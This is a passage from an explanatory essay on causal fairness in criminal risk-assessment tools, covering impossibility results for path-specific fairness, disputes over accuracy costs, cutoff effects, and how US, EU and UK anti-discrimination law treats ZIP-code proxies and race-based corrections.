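This is true only if L = S, so the tool has to treat long and short records alike, which means ignoring the record. The same holds if only 1% of people would change category, because L = 0.99L + 0.01S also requires L = S.

Nilforoshan and colleagues extend the argument to any number of categories:

1. Find the people with the highest chance of detention. Suppose it is 70%.
2. If their race were changed along the unfair pathways, their average chance would still have to be 70%.
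3. Their data after the change would vary, but no set of data can have a chance above 70%, since that is the highest there is.
4. An average of numbers that are no higher than 70% can equal 70% only if all of them are 70%.
5. So every set of data that these people might have had must also lead to a 70% chance of detention. If any set of data was possible for them, and the same is true of everyone else, then everyone has a 70% chance.

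The college can still use variables that race doesn't affect. If the college also knows each applicant's age, and race has no effect on age, the argument applies separately to people of each age. The college could then admit 30% of 18-year-olds and 50% of 25-year-olds, but it couldn't use test scores.

Suppose a tool uses a defendant's age, ZIP code and prior record, and race affects both ZIP code and record. If every pathway from race is unfair, and a person of a given age could have had any ZIP code and any record if their race had been different, then the tool can use only age. It would give a 20-year-old with no record the same score as a 20-year-old with five robbery convictions.

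By the same argument, blocking only the policing route could require the tool to ignore arrest records, which are evidence of what each defendant has done, but let it keep using the ZIP code, the proxy that caused the concern in the first place. Changing race along that route would change how many arrests are on a person's record but not the ZIP code that the tool sees, unless the developer also counts the tool's own use of the ZIP code as part of the unfair route.

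The paper's account of the college lottery has a gap. In the proof, the college sees the altered race as well as the altered test score, but in the paper's worked calculation for this pathway, it sees the applicant's actual race. In that case, the argument shows only that the chance of admission must be the same within each racial group. The college could give the two groups different chances, and its decisions would then depend only on race. This problem doesn't arise for a tool that doesn't use race.

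### When the argument fails

The argument depends on uncertainty about what each person's data would have been, so it fails if changing race would shift everyone's data by the same known amount. Suppose that being Black always adds exactly two arrests to a person's record. A tool could recommend detention for Black defendants with at least seven arrests and white defendants with at least five. Changing a defendant's race would shift both their record and the cutoff by two arrests, so the recommendation would stay the same.

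The earlier example of a Black resident with a score of 8 used an additive linear model. Changing race lowered Z by exactly 2, so the analyst could calculate a fair score of 6 without ignoring any variable. The method is usually harder to apply than this example suggests.

Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice, since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. A constant shift is even less plausible for arrests. It could require subtracting two arrests from every Black resident's record, which is impossible for someone with only one. Heavy patrols are also likely to add more arrests for a teenager who spends time on the street than for a neighbour who works nights.

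The theorem also doesn't apply to definitions that require equality only on average across larger groups, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. Suppose 40% of Black defendants have long records, and changing race would move 30% of them to the short category and 20% of the others to the long category. Each change affects 12% of all Black defendants, so the share with long records stays the same, and the average effect on Black defendants is zero however the tool uses the record. The average definition would therefore allow any use of the record for this group, although the strict definition would forbid using it at all.

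A developer must therefore choose between a requirement that may leave almost nothing to predict with and one that may protect few individuals. Intermediate versions are possible, such as equality on average among people of the same age. According to Nilforoshan and colleagues, policies that satisfy the looser definitions are typically still Pareto dominated, although their theorem assumes that the requirement applies to at least two separate groups.

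Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop these constraints and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity as one of the benefits. This still requires causal reasoning, because someone has to estimate the effects of each decision. It also requires a reliable measure of the results, which criminal justice often lacks.

### Accurate about arrests or about offences?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that researchers have used the wrong standard to measure how much fairness reduces accuracy. If arrests are a racially biased measure of crime, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime just as well or better.

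The researchers also used three causal methods on the COMPAS data and estimated that Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for location and other factors, but they didn't estimate separate effects for different pathways. They then split the scores into low risk (1 to 5) and high risk (6 to 10), trained an ordinary regression model, and compared it with versions that had to satisfy demographic parity.

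In the version closest to parity, accuracy fell by 30.9% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe this as a loss of accuracy in predicting rearrest. But they define the model's outcome as the COMPAS category, so the figures seem to show how far the model's predictions moved away from COMPAS's classifications.

They also used follow-up data to check the predictions against what happened over the next two years:

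| Type of error | Black defendants, before and after | Other defendants, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 63 → 2 | 27 → 1 |
| Labelled low risk but rearrested | 107 → 250 | 124 → 171 |

The article's conclusion reverses its earlier definitions of these errors, which it calls false negatives and false positives. The table uses the definitions in the conclusion, which fit the article's explanation that the fair model misses more people at high risk of rearrest. By these definitions, the constraint prevented 87 false alarms and added 190 missed rearrests, probably by labelling very few people of any race high risk. Equalised odds, a different constraint that requires equal error rates for each group, gave similar results.

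Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that many of the missed rearrests may not be a real harm. They cite figures showing that Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. They say a constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects predictions by about as much as bias distorts arrests.

The invented city of North, East and South shows when this is true. The arrest rate is twice as high in East as in North because of policing, and twice as high in South as in North because of offences. Suppose that race explains both differences. Blocking the policing route lowers the prediction for East from 20 arrests per 1,000 residents to 10, which makes it a worse prediction of arrests but a better guide to offences. Blocking the living conditions route lowers the prediction for South by the same amount, which makes it worse for both arrests and offences.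 Tests against arrest data would show a similar loss of accuracy in each case, although only blocking the living conditions route hides real crime.

Demographic parity can't separate these cases because it removes the whole gap between groups. It is the right correction only if the entire gap comes from how police record crime. That may be roughly true for drug possession, but it is much less likely for violent crime, where the differences between neighbourhoods seem too large for uneven recording to explain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, saying there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. But they admit that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and they have no data on offences to check whether it does.

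They also cite work by Emily Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate solutions. If so, a developer might find a fairer model without losing accuracy. This is a good reason to search for one, but across the models they trained in their own experiment, a smaller racial gap clearly went with lower accuracy.

Their article shows that a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests is different from a loss of public safety, but not that public safety would be unaffected. The argument is strongest for the policing pathway, where a path-specific correction would remove errors in the record and could preserve real differences.

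### Small changes near a cutoff

Most decisions are yes or no, so a small change in a score can have a large effect on someone near the cutoff and none on anyone else. How many decisions change depends on the size of the correction and how many people score just above the cutoff.

Suppose Black defendants' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and blocking a pathway lowers all of them by 2 points:

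| Cutoff for detention | Share detained before | Share detained after | Fall in the number detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 16% |
| 50 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 27% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 39% |

The correction is the same in each row, but its proportional effect is larger when the court detains only people with very high scores. It would barely change standard measures of accuracy. If the model's typical error is 20 points, its average squared error is 400, and lowering every score by 2 would add at most about 4, or 1%. Similarly, Jabri found that neighbourhood data hardly affected accuracy but accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in COMPAS scores.

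Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou found a real example in an earlier study of US mortgage applications from 2019. When they constrained a model to approve Black and other applicants at similar rates, its overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. But approvals of Black applicants rose by about 165%, from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of everyone else rose by 6%. The constraint wasn't path-specific, but a cutoff has the same effect whatever the reason for the correction.

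If an agency always fills a fixed number of High Risk places, correcting its risk scores can change who is in the group but not how many people are. Philadelphia's probation department could supervise only about 15% of its cases as High Risk. If a correction lowered some people's scores and the department still filled every place, it would have to lower the cutoff, and other people would move into the High Risk group although nothing about them had changed.

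The effect on decisions also depends on the people who use the scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of judges in Virginia who received risk scores at sentencing. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level, and Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. A correction that lowers a Black defendant's score could therefore have less effect on the sentence than its designers expect.

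## May a public agency use race to correct for the ZIP code?

In the worked example, blocking the policing route lowers the Black resident's score from 8 to 6. A white neighbour with the same ZIP code, policing and living conditions keeps a score of 8 if the reference race is white. A judge who detains everyone who scores 7 or more would jail the neighbour and release the Black resident, although the court's data on them differ only in race.

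A defender of the correction would say that race raised only the Black resident's score, so only that score needs lowering. The neighbour's lawyer would reply that the neighbour would be free if he were Black. Path-specific correction normally requires knowing each person's race, and the law often forbids an agency to use race this way.

### The US constitutional test

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds states, cities and counties, and courts apply the same principle to the federal government. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and its use of race to be narrowly tailored to that interest.

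In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court said its precedents had recognised only two compelling interests that can justify government use of race: avoiding imminent and serious risks to safety in prisons, and remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that broke the law. The Court added a third, compliance with the Voting Rights Act, but read the act so narrowly that it still struck down a congressional map Louisiana had drawn to include a second majority-Black district.

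A corrected bail score could qualify only as a remedy, and a correction for the policing route has a better chance than one for the living conditions route. If an investigation found that a city's police had unlawfully concentrated patrols in Black neighbourhoods, the city could argue that the correction removes the effects of that violation from its own records. The living conditions route would be much harder to tie to a specific violation because it reflects decades of decisions by lenders, estate agents, suburbs and federal agencies. In *Callais*, the Court gave old discrimination and the continuing "effects of societal discrimination" much less weight as evidence in voting cases.

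Narrow tailoring would be hard to show even for the policing route. A judge would want to know why the correction is 2 points and not 1 or 4, but the data often determine only a range. In the city with two types of ZIP code, the largest possible effect of changing Black residents' policing was almost twice the smallest.

### Proving intent when the variable is a ZIP code

A ZIP code is not a racial classification, so its use doesn't normally trigger strict scrutiny. Someone who challenges it under the Constitution has to prove that officials intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed more often than white applicants.

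In a 1979 case, the Court said that officials intend a disparity only if they chose a policy at least partly "because of" its harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A developer who knows that ZIP codes raise Black defendants' scores, but keeps them to improve accuracy, probably doesn't meet this standard, while an official who chose ZIP codes to target Black defendants would.

Statistics alone rarely prove intent in criminal cases. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study of the state's murder cases, which found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims, after adjusting for many other factors. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him because he hadn't shown that anyone in his own case acted with discriminatory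 purpose.

A city can usually use a ZIP code that raises Black residents' scores, but it usually can't use race to lower them again.

### Disparate impact and business necessity

Some statutes and regulations go further than the Constitution and restrict practices that have unequal effects, whatever the intent. Lawyers call this disparate impact liability. The best-developed version is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out its three steps:

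1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For police departments and courts, Title VI of the same act matters more. It covers programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department alone made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four recent years. Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, but from 1966 the department's regulations also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects, a rule that could have covered a risk tool that relied on ZIP codes.

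In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals couldn't sue under these regulations, so only the government could enforce them. By its own account, the department did little to enforce them. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of its funding recipients between 2020 and 2024, and it doesn't record how many concerned disparate impact.

### What changed after April 2025

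On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025), an executive order that told all federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI rules. The order argues that disparate impact liability pushes organisations into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on December 10, without asking for public comment. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. A Harvard Law School tracker lists similar changes at the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments, and a proposal to remove disparate impact from the federal fair housing rules. In July, the Education Department stopped treating unintended disparities in schools as discrimination, according to ABC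 News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the federal employment agency's Title VII guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. On its reading, a practice meets the business necessity test if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, so using ZIP codes would pass easily even if they only slightly improved a forecast.

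The Office of Legal Counsel also says in its opinion that race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. If that is right, a city might break the law by deleting ZIP codes to reduce a racial gap. But the point is not settled. To support it, the Office cites, among other opinions, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy, which the appeals court had upheld.

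The Attorney General had taken a similar position in a July 2025 Department of Justice memo, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination*. Under the memo, recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up is unlawful discrimination by proxy. A legal commentary published by Mondaq says this position appears to conflict with the rulings of several courts.

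The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private claims and state-law claims. California's Racial Justice Act, for instance, lets defendants challenge racial disparities in charging and sentencing without proving intent. Illinois bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The executive order told the Attorney General to look for grounds to override state disparate impact laws, so some of these protections may face challenges.

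The federal changes matter less for crime prediction than they might seem to, because the Constitution never barred unintended disparities and, since 2001, individuals have been unable to enforce the Title VI regulations. The main change is that the federal government can no longer press a police department or court over a tool that causes unjustified but unintended disparities.

### Business necessity as a set of pathways

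Causal fairness researchers have tried to turn the legal defence into mathematics. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, represent business necessity as a list of pathways, each marked 1 if it is permitted and 0 if it is not. They then apply two rules:

- If a pathway is not permitted, race must have no effect on the prediction along it.
- If a pathway is permitted, the effect of race on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome along the same pathway.

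Like Edström and colleagues' fair tuning, the second rule constrains even permitted effects. It stops a developer from exaggerating a real difference and calling the result a business necessity.

The rules lead to demographic parity if no pathway is permitted and to predictive parity if every pathway is. Under predictive parity, people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their race. Researchers had already proved that a model can't satisfy both unless race and the outcome are unrelated. Plečko and Bareinboim treat them as ends of a range, with the permitted pathways determining where a model should fall.

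They demonstrate this with the COMPAS data from Broward County. In their example, an imaginary court permits differences associated with age and gender, but not the direct effect of race or its effect through criminal record and charge. The table shows how much each adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points:

| Source of the gap | Permitted? | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS | Corrected model |
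|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | No | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Criminal record and charge | No | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Age and gender | Yes | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails because the first two figures in its column are clearly different from zero. The corrected model passes because its first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero and its third is close enough to the figure for recorded reoffending.

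Plečko and Bareinboim's conclusion that COMPAS violates anti-discrimination law is too strong. They treat a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of race. But, as with Nabi and Shpitser's estimate, answers to the COMPAS questionnaire could account for that effect. Also, a court would consider business necessity only if a law made the county liable for unintended disparities.

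The translation is also loose because the law evaluates practices rather than pathways. An employer defends a test or a hiring rule as a whole, and a court would probably ask whether using ZIP codes was justified, which covers both the policing route and the living conditions route. The usual defence does not require a judge to accept one route and reject the other, though a plaintiff could propose a model that blocks the policing route as a less harmful alternative.

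That proposal belongs to the third legal step, which has no equivalent in the list of pathways. The outcome would then depend largely on how the court tested whether the alternative was "equally effective". A model that blocks the policing route may predict offences better but arrests worse. If the court had only arrest data, the alternative would look less effective.

The rule for permitted pathways has a similar problem. In the invented city, South has 100 more offences per 1,000 residents than North, and police make arrests for 10% of offences in both places. The additional offences lead to 10 more arrests per 1,000 residents. If police made arrests for 20% of offences in both places, the same offences would lead to 20. A model required to match the effect on recorded arrests would then double the permitted difference, even though living conditions and offending hadn't changed.

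Finally, someone has to decide what goes on the list. Plečko and Bareinboim say that society and the law usually decide this, but they call the choice in their own example "arbitrary". They also classify ZIP code as a confounder, as they did in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. That classification would settle the status of both routes before a court had considered them. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of business necessity would permit almost every pathway that helps prediction, while a stricter reading would permit fewer. Choosing between these readings is a legal and moral decision, though the mathematics can be used with either.

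### The European Union's ban on profiling

The EU's AI Act instead bans selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits. The act's preamble lists place of residence among the characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the provisions on fines since August 2025.

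The word "solely" narrows the ban. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The act classifies other tools for assessing the risk of offending as high-risk. Police may use these, subject to requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight that take effect later than the ban. It isn't always clear whether a tool is banned or high-risk. One that combines an address with past convictions might count as high-risk, even if heavy policing had influenced the convictions.

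Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, place-based prediction is mostly outside the ban because it assesses areas rather than people. Police can therefore generally use a forecast to send patrols to a postcode. The ban can apply if they attribute an area's risk to a person, and it prohibits a system that labels someone a likely offender solely for living there.

The ban doesn't depend on race or causal pathways. It would protect a white resident judged by address alone as much as a Black resident, but it wouldn't remove the effect of race from a permitted tool.

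### Indirect discrimination and the equality duty in Britain

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers public bodies as well as employers. A rule that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular race at a disadvantage and the organisation can't show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Intent is not required. A police force could face such a claim if its risk tool used postcodes and they raised the scores of one ethnic group more than others. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would probably be about whether using postcodes was proportionate, given how much they helped and whether a less harmful tool would do.

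The person bringing the claim doesn't have to identify the pathway. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had lower pass rates on a test required for promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that they had to show the disadvantage but not explain it. Causal evidence would still be useful when the organisation tried to justify the rule. A police force, for example, would have a weaker case for using postcodes if their predictive value came mostly from its own patrols.

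Under the public sector equality duty, public bodies must also give due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. The duty concerns how officials make decisions and doesn't guarantee any particular result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it while testing live facial recognition, because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court said this didn't excuse the force. By the same reasoning, a force that bought a secret risk formula, or used a tool like Durham's HART, should investigate how postcode data affect its predictions.

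The duty doesn't let officials adjust scores by race however they like. Treating someone worse because of race is direct discrimination, which an organisation generally can't defend as proportionate. The act allows some positive action to overcome a disadvantage, but this probably wouldn't permit a force to detain one neighbour and release the other.

### Race in audits, in training and in decisions

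An agency can use race at several stages, and the legal risk generally rises as race gets closer to the individual decision:

| Use of race | Legal risk in the United States | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Lowest | The audit measures unfair influence but doesn't remove it |
| Training, with no use of each person's race afterwards | Moderate and unsettled | It can't subtract the part of a person's score that is due to race |
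| Correcting each person's score | Highest | Nothing, if the causal model is right |

Even current federal policy offers some support for auditing. Under the Justice Department's Title VI regulations, funding recipients should still have racial and ethnic data available, and the department says that data on unequal outcomes can help to prove intent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the July 2025 memo advised recipients to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, in tension with the later repeal. Researchers also used recorded race to test California's race-blind charging system, which hides race from prosecutors.

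Acting on an audit is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven violated Title VII when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This suggests that agencies should audit a model before they use it, and not change the results once they know who would gain and lose. The case concerned employment, so it is only a guide to how courts might treat a crime model.

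Using race only in training can fix part of the ZIP code problem. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a simple method in 2011: include race when fitting the model, then give everyone the same value for race when using it. Suppose that ZIP code contributes 2Z to the outcome, as in the worked example, and that officers' different treatment of Black and white neighbours adds another 4 points for Black residents. With the same variances as before, the models would be:

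| Model | Prediction, apart from a constant | Racial gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without race | 3Z | 6 |
| Trained with race, and using each person's race | 2Z + 4A | 8 |
| Trained with race, then using the same value for everyone | 2Z | 4 |

The model trained without race gives ZIP code too much weight, because the ZIP code partly stands in for race. The third model avoids this, and it gives neighbours with the same data the same score. But the remaining 4 points are the effect of race through the ZIP code, 2 through policing and 2 through living conditions, and the method can't block one of these routes without blocking the other.

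A developer could block the policing route without using race by leaving out both policing and the ZIP code. But this also discards information unrelated to race, which is why the Black resident got a 4 instead of a 6 under this method. Guessing each person's race from their name and address would recover some precision, but a court would probably treat a decision based on guessed race much like one based on recorded race.

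Under both the Equality Act and US law, using race to correct individual scores is the hardest use to defend. Since 1991, Congress has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race. European data rules make a similar distinction between uses. The AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, when they have no adequate alternative. In Britain, one legal ground for processing ethnicity data covers equality monitoring but excludes decisions about particular people, although police data used for law enforcement come under separate rules.

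An agency's most promising option is probably to correct for policing without using race, by scoring everyone as if their area had the city's average level of policing. The Black resident and the white neighbour would then both score 5. The agency could defend this as more accurate, since arrests overstate offending where there are more patrols. The correction also removes differences in policing unrelated to race, which makes predictions of arrests worse but may make predictions of offences better. It needs good data on patrols, and it still lets race affect the score through living conditions. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the same correction could be unlawful if officials adopted it to change the racial balance of the people they detain.
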